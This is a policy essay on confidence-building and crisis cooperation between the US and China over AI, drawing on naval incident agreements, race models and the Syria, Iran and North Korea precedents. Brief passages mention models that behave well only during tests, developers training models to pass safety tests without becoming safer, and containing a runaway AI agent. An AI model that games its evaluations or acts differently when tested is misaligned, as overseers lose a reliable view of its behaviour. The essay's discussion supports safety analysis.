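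The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each, because they treated it as a practical matter. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Its main rules were simple:

- Ships keep well clear of each other, and a ship that is watching another does not get in its way.
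- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them.
- Ships use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans preferred to rely on seamanship. The Americans also insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines, whose movements were among each navy's best-kept secrets. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or stop the two sides from spying on each other.

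These rules were unusually easy to check. A captain could see whether a gun was pointing at him, and his crew could photograph it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, complaints went through the naval attachés in the two capitals. This kept most of them out of the newspapers. The two navies also met every year to review the past year's incidents. The first review led to a 1973 protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's merchant ships.

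The review nearly failed in 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the Navy considered postponing the May meeting. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponement because the review was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the more lavish entertainment, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

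Both navies changed their behaviour because of these meetings. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

Serious incidents are usually estimated to have fallen from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The Naval Historical Foundation (2016) reports only that the number "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade. No one can be sure how much of the decline was due to the agreement, because relations also improved in the early 1970s and the Vietnam War ended. But the Soviet fleet kept growing and relations were poor again by 1980, which makes the lower figure more impressive.

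The agreement worked less well when the two sides disagreed about where it applied. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow regarded as its own. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported several aggressive Russian encounters with American ships and aircraft within a year, although the two navies had just reaffirmed the agreement at their annual meeting in Naples. The navies were still meeting in May 2021, after missing a year because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The agreement seems to have done more to keep the two navies talking than to restrain a government that wanted to intimidate the other side.

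Other countries copied it. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists 12 NATO members, including the United States, that signed agreements of this type with Moscow.

### Why the Chinese version achieved less

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed an agreement on military maritime consultations. It provided for annual meetings and working groups but set no rules for how ships or aircraft should behave. When the EP-3 collision happened three years later, the two countries had no agreed standard for judging either pilot.

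At the meetings, American officers wanted to discuss how to conduct encounters safely, while the Chinese side wanted to discuss why American surveillance ships and planes were operating near China at all. China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, a claim the United States rejects. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the USNS *Impeccable*, about 75 miles south of Hainan. An American captain might see this as a breach of good seamanship, and a Chinese official as law enforcement.

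The two governments added rules of behaviour for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015. These were similar in scope to the 1972 agreement, but they were voluntary and did not settle the legal dispute. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to October 2023, which it said was more than in the previous decade. The lack of rules was therefore only part of the problem.

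Reciprocity was probably more important. Soviet ships followed American carriers around the world and watched the American coast, so Soviet captains needed protection as much as American ones did. China's navy had much less to gain from rules that made American patrols safer. Beijing was also more willing to cancel meetings when relations were bad. It called off the maritime consultations, among other talks, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, whereas the American and Soviet navies had met five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

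An AI agreement is more likely to last if each power expects to be affected by the other's accidents. It should also be possible to judge compliance without first settling what each power is entitled to do.

### Human control of military decisions

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The one-sentence statement included no definitions and no provision for inspections or follow-up meetings. Foreign governments can read a nuclear power's published doctrine, but they cannot examine the software in its command bunkers. They also could not tell whether an officer who approved a launch had considered the evidence or merely accepted a machine's recommendation.

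The promise is also easy to keep, because no leader has an obvious reason to give up that decision. Keeping it is therefore weak evidence that a government is reliable. The promise may matter more inside each government, where an officer who opposes automating part of the launch process can now cite the president's words.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, call the statement a clear red line and want Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022, so Russia is the important omission. Xiao and colleagues accept that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that both governments would find it hard to open these systems to each other. They suggest breaking the systems down into steps and deciding which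 steps are too dangerous to automate.

In his reply to Sisson, Kahl proposes a further pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. This would address a more tempting form of misconduct but be just as hard to check, since the victim would know about a breach only if its own defenders found the intruder, and might not want to admit the breach.

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi extended the pledge of human control beyond nuclear weapons to military AI, but it is unclear how far. AsiaOne reports that Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no major military operation should start without a human. The first version might already be out of date, because both navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, though not everyone would call that AI. The second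 does not define "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Trump also said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

### Rules for autonomous vehicles

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the naval model to AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), proposing an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. It would set rules for how such systems behave around another country's forces. These rules would cover behaviour that the other side can see, unlike a pledge about human control.

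For unmanned boats, the rules might require a minimum distance from crewed ships, a light or radio signal to show that nobody is steering, and a ban on pointing weapons at passing vessels. These details are inferred from the 1972 agreement. Radar and video could establish a violation without anyone inspecting the software. The rules could also cover every unmanned vessel, which avoids the problem Kahl raises, that outsiders rarely know whether a machine uses AI. If the imaginary patrol boat had been programmed to stay 500 metres from any crewed ship, it would probably not have come close enough to ram the cutter, however its software classified the cutter's turn.

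Unmanned vessels also change how the rules would work. A single fault could make every unmanned boat in a fleet break the rules at once. But a navy could correct all of them with one update, whereas the Soviet navy had to get thousands of sailors to comply when it agreed to stop a practice. Crews may also be more willing to interfere with an unmanned vehicle. In December 2016 Chinese sailors took an American underwater drone out of the water off the Philippines, within sight of the ship operating it, and China returned it five days later.

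Kahl also wants both sides to require human approval before using any weapon in a routine encounter. This would be valuable if both sides kept to it, but neither side could tell from the other's shot whether a human had approved it.

### Notice of large tests

A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it warned Washington before firing a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Satellites detect launches, so a failure to give notice is easy to spot.

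Kahl suggests giving notice of military exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, and then sharing a summary of the safety lessons. A large swarm over the sea is fairly easy to observe, but software tests are not. A satellite photograph of a data centre, for example, cannot show whether the computers inside are training a new model, testing an old one or serving customers.

Even so, notice of some software tests might be useful. If an American laboratory planned to test hundreds of cyber agents over a weekend, a notice would give Chinese officials an innocent explanation for strange traffic from its servers, though it could also provide cover for a real attack. The notice would be more believable if it listed the addresses the test would use, so that the recipient could block them.

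### Exchanging ways to test models

The most recent plan is an exchange of testing methods, which Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to produce. The Straits Times reported that it would cover advanced models before their release, but there is no public sign that the exchange has taken place. Kahl had proposed a similar exchange for military AI, in which the two sides would share testing principles and documentation but not code.

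One government can check another's test results by repeating the test. If American testers described how they had measured the cyber skills of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, Chinese testers could download the same model and see whether they got the same result. A large difference would mean that one side had made a mistake or concealed part of the method. Matching results would show that both sides were measuring the same thing, which would help them in an emergency, though either government could still be testing its secret models improperly.

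| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the other side could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Agreed in 2024 | Published doctrine | Software in command systems |
| Human involvement in major military action | Announced by Bessent in November 2026 | Very little | Whether a human really decided |
| No AI interference with nuclear command | Proposed | Intrusions that its defenders find | Everything they miss |
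| Rules for autonomous vehicles | Proposed | Distance, signals and aim | Who or what was in control |
| Notice of AI-enabled exercises | Proposed | Whether a visible exercise had a notice | Exercises carried out in software |
| Exchange of testing methods | Planned | Results on public models | Results on unreleased models |

In the table, the measures that leaders have agreed on are among the hardest to check, while the rules for vehicles, which are among the easiest, remain a proposal. This may be because leaders give up nothing by signing a pledge that nobody can check.

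### What unofficial talks have contributed

Experts outside government have discussed these measures for much longer than officials have, in meetings that diplomats call Track 2 dialogues. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, led the first three rounds, which covered topics such as targets and data that should be off limits to AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported.

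The experts' most concrete product is a glossary, which came out in August 2024 after five years. In China Daily, Kahl called it a shared glossary, but Brookings describes two parallel ones, one by each country's experts. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, thought it was useful because it showed where and why the definitions differed. The experts had chosen a real problem, since two years later the two governments left both "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" undefined.

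Unofficial talks can also go into more depth than official ones, and can continue when official ones stop. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese experts were holding a separate, more detailed discussion in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Many participants have close government ties, and some, like Kahl, have held senior posts, so ideas can reach officials without being formally proposed.

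It is much harder to show that these talks changed a government's decision. Participants had discussed military AI for five years before Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons, but the leaders might have made it without the talks. Also, most of the evidence for the talks' influence comes from people who took part.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

So far it has seemed that the more each side knows about the other, the better. Some models of technology races suggest otherwise. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It makes four main assumptions:

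- Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity", so under full enmity losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

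Suppose two teams under full enmity have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know these numbers. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, it would score 0.4, and its rival could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.1. The rival would do so because a small chance of success is better than nothing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.5 that the rival cannot beat but makes the risk of disaster 70%.

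Now suppose each team knows only its own capability and thinks the other's could be anything from 0 to 1. Each team's best choice is then a safety level of half its own capability. The leader chooses 0.4 and still wins, and the risk is 60%. Disclosure makes the world less safe here, because the leader learns that the race is close. If the rival's capability had been only 0.2, the leader would have learned that it could raise its safety level to 0.6 without losing, and disclosure would have cut the risk from 60% to 40%.

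Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. But the two kinds of knowledge have different effects. The table gives the average risk of disaster in a two-team race, calculated from the same assumptions. The leader in this race is as careful as it can be without giving its rival a reason to overtake it.

| What each team knows | Full enmity, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Full enmity, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Half enmity, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
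|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Most of the increase comes when teams learn their own capabilities. Washington and Beijing already have a fair idea of theirs, so an agreement to disclose would move them from the second row to the third. This makes no difference in the first case. It raises the risk in the second, where capabilities vary more, because a team can often assume that it is well ahead and becomes careless when it finds out that it isn't. It lowers the risk in the third, where enmity is lower, because a rival has less reason to overtake a careful leader.

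In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also found that knowing a rival's capabilities can increase the risk in a close race where states trade safety for performance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this reasoning with a laboratory experiment in which players who fell behind developed their technology less safely. Uncertainty may also restrain a leader. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries choose between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a frontrunner may be more inclined to race if it is sure of winning.

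This is a good argument against telling a rival how strong one's unreleased models are, how many chips are training the next one, or when it will be ready. The argument is weaker for released models, since government testers publish estimates of the gap every few months.

The argument applies differently to safety methods. In the Armstrong model, teams give up some performance to be safer. A method that reduced this loss would let both teams be more careful at the same level of performance, though they might use some of the improvement to go faster instead.

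Knowing whether a rival is being careful can help, and these results do not show that it is dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that would stop developing a dangerous technology if, and only if, their rivals stopped. When the firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will give up first. Better information about who has stopped would help them, as it would help two governments in a stag hunt.

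### Could testing exchanges leak useful capabilities?

Tests can help a rival even if neither side reveals its results. A good test of whether a model can break into a power company's network is also a good exercise for training a model to do so. Testers also develop techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a military could use. A government's choice of tests can reveal what it fears. A developer that knows the exact questions in a safety test can train its model to pass without making the model safer.

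American officials faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s they publicly described the principle behind the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, partly in the hope that Moscow would fit similar ones, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would endanger Americans. In the 1990s, however, Washington reportedly refused a Chinese request for help with such locks because officials worried about giving away weapons secrets. They may have refused because explaining how to build a lock reveals much more than explaining why it is useful.

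Kahl's limit, sharing principles but not code, follows the same logic. The two sides could describe what they test for, how they try to stop a model from behaving well only during tests, and what result would delay a release. They could keep the test questions and their best techniques for improving a model's performance to themselves. Less would leak, but the exchange would be harder to check because neither side could rerun the other's tests.

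*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a different reply from former American officials, who argue that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can also see it. If the talks mainly served American intelligence, Beijing would have good reason to send delegates who knew very little.

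Open-weight models would avoid much of the difficulty. Both sides could run a few non-sensitive tests on a model that anyone can already download, then compare the results. Neither would reveal anything about its secret models, and the results would not help a rival much. Even this might take longer than it should. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, but did not, even though they are in the same country, under the same laws, and had already tested each other's models once, in 2025.

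## Dividing the work among the powers

Even if Beijing believes an American warning, someone has to find out what went wrong, write a fix and clear machines in several countries. The proposal would divide these jobs among the powers. Rivals have divided dangerous technical work before, in dealing with Syria's chemical weapons and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Each arrangement achieved something but later fell short.

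### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to an American intelligence estimate cited in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). The United States threatened air strikes against Bashar al-Assad's government, which blamed rebels. Russia proposed instead that Assad give up his chemical weapons. By the end of September the two powers had agreed on a plan and the UN Security Council had endorsed it. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

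Most of this had to leave the country, which was in a civil war. After street protests, Albania refused to host the destruction, so the United States offered to neutralise the most dangerous chemicals on a ship. The UN oversaw the operation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning these weapons. The table combines the plan in the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Multinational effort to remove chemical arms kicks off tomorrow, OPCW says* (2013) with the record in the OPCW's *Workshop on the Lessons Learned from the International Maritime Operation* (2015).

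| Country | Its part |
|---|---|
| Syria | Packing the chemicals at 12 sites and driving them to the port of Latakia |
| Russia | Trucks, water tanks and a naval escort |
| United States | 3,000 drums, GPS locators, and the ship *Cape Ray* with its neutralising equipment |
| China | Ten ambulances, surveillance cameras and a naval escort |
| Denmark and Norway | Two cargo ships and naval escorts |
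| Italy | A port for moving the worst chemicals to the *Cape Ray* |
| Britain, Finland and Germany | Disposal of other chemicals and waste, plus a Finnish emergency team |

Each country in the effort to destroy Syria's chemical weapons took on a task that it could do and the others would accept. Western governments had balked at giving Syria military transport equipment because Assad's army might have used it against his opponents. Russia had no such worry, and its aircraft delivered 75 trucks in three days, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Sends Armored Trucks to Assad to Transport Toxins* (2013). The powers could also watch each other. The Moscow Times' *Russia Airlifts Trucks to Syria as Part of Chemical Weapon Destruction Plan* describes a plan to track the Russian trucks with American satellite equipment and Chinese cameras. China's share was small, but it gave Beijing a visible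 stake in the result.

The first containers left Latakia on 7 January 2014. Fighting and bad weather caused delays, and the operation missed its 31 March deadline for destroying the most dangerous chemicals. The last declared material left Syria on 23 June (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, 2014). By 19 August the *Cape Ray* had neutralised its 600 tonnes. Üzümcü (2014) said in *Statement by the OPCW Director-General on the Destruction of Syrian Chemicals* that 581 tonnes of this was DF, an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin.

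But Assad had not declared everything. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and in 2021 the OPCW took away Syria's voting rights. More evidence emerged after Assad fell in 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical-weapons programme (United Nations, *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria's Chemical-Weapons Programme*). In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta (United Nations, *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In July the OPCW's executive council decided by consensus to restore Syria's rights (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). By September the new government had destroyed 42 aerial bombs.

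The division of labour did not cause this failure, since the powers removed what Syria had declared, and the OPCW had doubted the declaration since 2014. Cooperation ended where the powers' interests diverged, as when Russia vetoed an extension in November 2017 of the investigation that had blamed Assad's government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Rivals can share the work of removing a danger they all acknowledge, but they find it much harder to search together for something that one of them would rather not find. An AI agent could raise the same problem if its developer listed only some of the places where it had run.

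### Iran's uranium and the Arak reactor

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Russia's main task was to take most of Iran's enriched uranium. On 28 December Iran shipped out more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium materials, according to World Nuclear News' *USA applauds Iran's uranium shipment to Russia*. In return Iran received natural uranium, some of it from Kazakhstan, and it could keep only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium (Sanger and Kramer 2015, *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia*).

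Inquirer's *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* reports both the American figure for the shipment and a lower one from Iranian media, which said Iran had sent 8.5 tonnes and received about 140 tonnes of natural uranium in return. The American figure included scrap metal and unfinished fuel plates, which might explain the difference. According to USIP's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal*, Secretary of State John Kerry said the shipment had more than tripled the time Iran would need to make enough material for one weapon, previously two to three months.

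The powers also planned to rebuild the reactor at Arak so that it would produce less plutonium. Iran would own and manage the project under the European External Action Service's *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*. Dawn reported that China would help redesign and build the reactor, the United States would review the design, the three European countries would take part in the review, and Russia would advise. According to *State Department Spokesman Mark Toner's Statement on Redesign of Iran's Arak Reactor*, China and the United States would also co-chair the working group. The arrangement was clever because China got the engineering work while the United States could check that the new design addressed its concerns.

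President Trump left the agreement in May 2018. Britain replaced the United States as co-chair of the Arak group, so the group survived for a while. But in May 2019 Washington threatened sanctions against anyone who helped Iran exchange enriched uranium for natural uranium, and in July Iran passed the 300 kg limit. A year later Washington ended the waivers that had protected foreign companies working at Arak. Nobody finished the new reactor, and Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

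Trump withdrew the United States because he objected to the agreement itself, not to how the powers had divided the work. But the division made the withdrawal more damaging, because Chinese and European companies could not do their part without protection from American sanctions. Tasks that a power could finish in one go held up better than long ones. The uranium shipped to Russia in 2015 stayed there after the withdrawal, although Iran could enrich more.

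### North Korea and the five working groups

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. On 13 February 2007, it reached an agreement in Beijing with the other members of the Six-Party Talks: China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Under the agreement, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), North Korea would shut down its nuclear plant at Yongbyon within 60 days in return for 50,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It could receive another 950,000 tonnes, or equivalent aid, if it disabled the plant and declared all its nuclear programmes.

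Five working groups divided the rest:

- China led the group on denuclearisation, which would oversee the shutdown and the return of inspectors, according to Energy Daily.
- South Korea led the group on energy and economic aid.
- Russia led the group on peace and security in the region.
- The United States and North Korea discussed their own relations.
- Japan and North Korea did the same.

From the start, it was uncertain whether all five partners would share the costs. Scoop's *Nth Korea* reported a South Korean negotiator as saying that they would bear the 950,000 tonnes equally, but the Acronym Institute noted that Japan would not contribute. Japan refused to pay until North Korea accounted for the Japanese citizens it had abducted.

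Russia took on a different task, helping to return money to North Korea. North Korea would not shut down Yongbyon until it recovered about $25 million that had been frozen in a Macau bank after American accusations of money laundering, but other banks were afraid to handle the money. In June 2007 Russia let the money pass through its central bank to a commercial bank in the Russian Far East, and Yongbyon closed the following month.

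In October the six governments endorsed the working groups' reports and agreed on further steps, set out in the Six-Party Talks' *Second Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement*. North Korea handed over a declaration in June 2008 and blew up the plant's cooling tower. The talks broke down that December over how inspectors would check the declaration. North Korea quit the talks in April 2009 and tested a second weapon in May.

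By then North Korea's partners had delivered roughly three-quarters of the promised oil or its equivalent. North Korea had a grievance over the shortfall and had slowed the disabling work in 2008, complaining of late deliveries. The division of labour was therefore a minor cause. The dispute over inspections was more serious, and North Korea may never have meant to give up its weapons.

### Weakest links and best shots

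Whether sharing a task helps depends partly on how the contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the standard account in 1983. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so this is a weakest-link task, whose success depends on the least capable participant. If the citizens were instead shooting at an incoming missile, a single hit would save everyone. That is a best-shot task, which succeeds if any one participant succeeds.

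Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link task, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot task.

Suppose copies of an AI agent are running in the territory of three powers, and all three must contain it. Their chances of success are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. In a separate task, the three powers try to detect a new agent, with chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and only one needs to succeed. The joint chance of detection is 1 minus the product of their three chances of missing the agent.

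| Situation | Calculation | Joint chance |
|---|---|---|
| All three must contain the agent | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.51 |
| The weakest improves to 0.8 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.68 |
| The strongest improves to 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.53 |
| One detection is enough | 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8) | 0.78 |

Helping the weakest power is much more useful here than perfecting the strongest, partly because the weakest improved by 0.2 and the strongest by only 0.04. If the weakest had also improved by only 0.04, the joint chance would have been 0.55, still higher than the 0.53 from perfecting the strongest.

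For detection, by contrast, improving the best detector helps more than improving the worst. Raising the best from 0.6 to 0.7 would increase the joint chance of detection from 0.78 to 0.83, while raising the worst from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase it only to 0.80. The two weaker detectors are still worth having, because without them the chance would be 0.6.

All these calculations assume that one power's success or failure does not change the odds for the others. If instead each power's success meant that every power at least as likely to succeed did so too, the chance that all three contain the agent would rise to 0.6, and the chance that at least one detects it would fall to 0.6.

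An agent that gets past one country's defences is likely to get past similar defences elsewhere. Testers who share methods may also share blind spots, as the British and American governments' testers might after assessing Kimi K3 together. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that China has been building its own safety benchmark. If China's tests are really different, they might catch something the others miss. Washington and Beijing therefore have a reason to exchange testing methods without making all their tests the same.

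The two kinds of task also create different incentives. In Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison's 1989 experiments, players contributed close to the ideal amount to weakest-link tasks but often left best-shot tasks to each other. A power that wants an agent contained cannot leave its own part to a rival, so lack of ability is a bigger problem than lack of effort. Weakest-link tasks can still fail if each power fears that the others will do little, because doing more than they do would achieve nothing. In 1990 John Van Huyck and colleagues found that groups of 14 to 16 players quickly fell to the lowest level of effort, while most fixed pairs reached the highest. Two powers might therefore manage a task at which a large coalition would fail, although students playing for small sums are only a rough guide to governments.

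### Assigning the tasks in an AI crisis

The following allocation is inferred from these two kinds of task and from who controls the machines, companies and records. No government has published one like it.

| Task | Kind of task | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the incident | Best-shot | Every power that can, separately |
| Diagnosing the cause | Best-shot, but dependent on the developer's records | The developer's home power, with a second country checking |
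| Writing the patch | Best-shot | One power, with another in reserve |
| Installing the patch | Weakest-link | Every power, on its own territory |
| Tracing chips | Mostly weakest-link | Every country that sells, ships or hosts them |
| Restraining a company | Weakest-link if rival companies can do the same thing | Each company's home power |
| Reassuring third countries | Weakest-link | Every power, from an agreed set of facts |

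**Detection** needs little coordination. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's help. But when one power detects an incident, the others benefit only if it tells them, so even a best-shot task depends on the warning channel.

The government that can reach the developer's engineers and logs has to lead the diagnosis, but its rival will suspect it of protecting its own company. Arak suggests having one country do the technical work and another review it. If an American laboratory's agent had damaged Chinese banks, for example, American engineers could explain the fault and experts from a country acceptable to both sides, perhaps Singapore, could check the explanation against the logs.

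One good engineering team can write a **patch** for everyone, but each country has to install it. In the worked example, once the strongest power had a 95% chance of clearing its own machines, its engineers would do more good by helping the weakest. American officials might find that hard to defend at home if the weakest power were a rival.

Tracing chips matters if someone is running a dangerous system on hardware that no government knows about. Sellers know who first bought the chips, transit countries know where they went next, and the host country can inspect the data centre. Smugglers will use the route with the weakest controls. China has little reason to help enforce American export controls, so Washington would have a better chance of getting its help if it asked only about the chips involved in an incident and promised not to use the answers for anything else.

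One government can restrain a company under its authority, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June 2026. That may be enough if only one company has the dangerous ability. But when the US government asked AI companies to pause their work on encryption, it could do nothing about a Chinese laboratory that might be close to the same discovery. In such a case, both governments have to act.

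**Reassurance** can easily fail if the two powers contradict each other. If Washington tells Indonesia that an incident was an accident and Beijing calls it an attack, Indonesia will not know whether to disconnect its networks. It would help if both powers confirmed the same few facts, such as which machines are affected and which repair works, and left blame for later. They could do this without endorsing each other's explanation.

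Governments would have to settle most of this in advance. Nearly four months passed between the US–Russian agreement on Syria and the first shipment, whereas an AI agent might leave governments only hours to respond. Even in Syria, the OPCW had begun planning for possible scenarios in 2012, before the agreement, according to *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015). Governments could plan in advance without a long treaty. Participants at the OPCW's workshop said that once the Security Council had given the operation a legal basis, they needed few further formal agreements, and some thought this informality had helped.

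### What the AI institutes already share

The closest thing to a standing division of labour in AI is a network of government testing bodies, founded in November 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

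The network's founding statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada), committed members to work together on research, testing, guidance and wider participation. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members also narrowed their work to the science of evaluation.

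They do share out some of this work. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guide to good practice, written for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, compare results fairly and get a model's best performance. Three members had each taken on a further question:

- Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.
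- Canada's institute considered what evaluators should publish. It favoured openness about purpose and method, but would hold back details of tests involving weapons or cyberattacks.
- France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to start by asking which decision their results could change.

This is useful preparation for a crisis, because officials who measure the same way will understand each other's results sooner. But the network has announced no crisis duties, and nobody has said which member would diagnose a runaway agent or whom the others should call in an emergency.

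China is the most important country missing from the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the network's founders left it out. India and Russia are not members either. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which it describes as its counterpart to other countries' institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The network can help detect problems in Chinese open-weight models, but it has no partner inside China for the tasks every power must perform.

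Adding CnAISDA would only partly solve this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists CnAISDA among many Chinese bodies with an interest in the subject, including several ministries, the security services and the army. It finds that Beijing has no clearly empowered evaluator of the most advanced AI. Washington has a similar problem, with at least nine agencies involved and none clearly in charge of testing models or deciding on their release. Each government would have to settle which of its own agencies does what before the two could divide the work between them.

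### When a power withholds its part

A power with an essential task can ask for something in return for doing it. China used rare earths this way when it restricted exports in response to American tariffs. According to the Associated Press, the White House was still trying in September 2026 to restore shipments to levels it considered appropriate. In an AI crisis, Beijing might refuse to share a diagnosis until Washington relaxed its chip controls, or Washington might delay a repair until Beijing made trade concessions.

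A country's refusal to clear its own machines is a weaker threat, because the agent would keep damaging that country. The greatest leverage comes from records and repairs that a power can withhold with little harm to itself.

The obvious safeguard is a reserve for each task. Trapp describes how, in Syria, a planning group of national experts and OPCW staff identified the gaps and listed possible suppliers. Suppose the weakest power, with a 0.6 chance of doing its part, had a reserve that would succeed half the time when that power failed. The chance of that part being done would rise to 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8, and the chance of every part being done would rise from 0.51 to 0.68. In AI, a second laboratory could act as a reserve for writing a patch, but nobody could replace China in inspecting a Chinese data centre.

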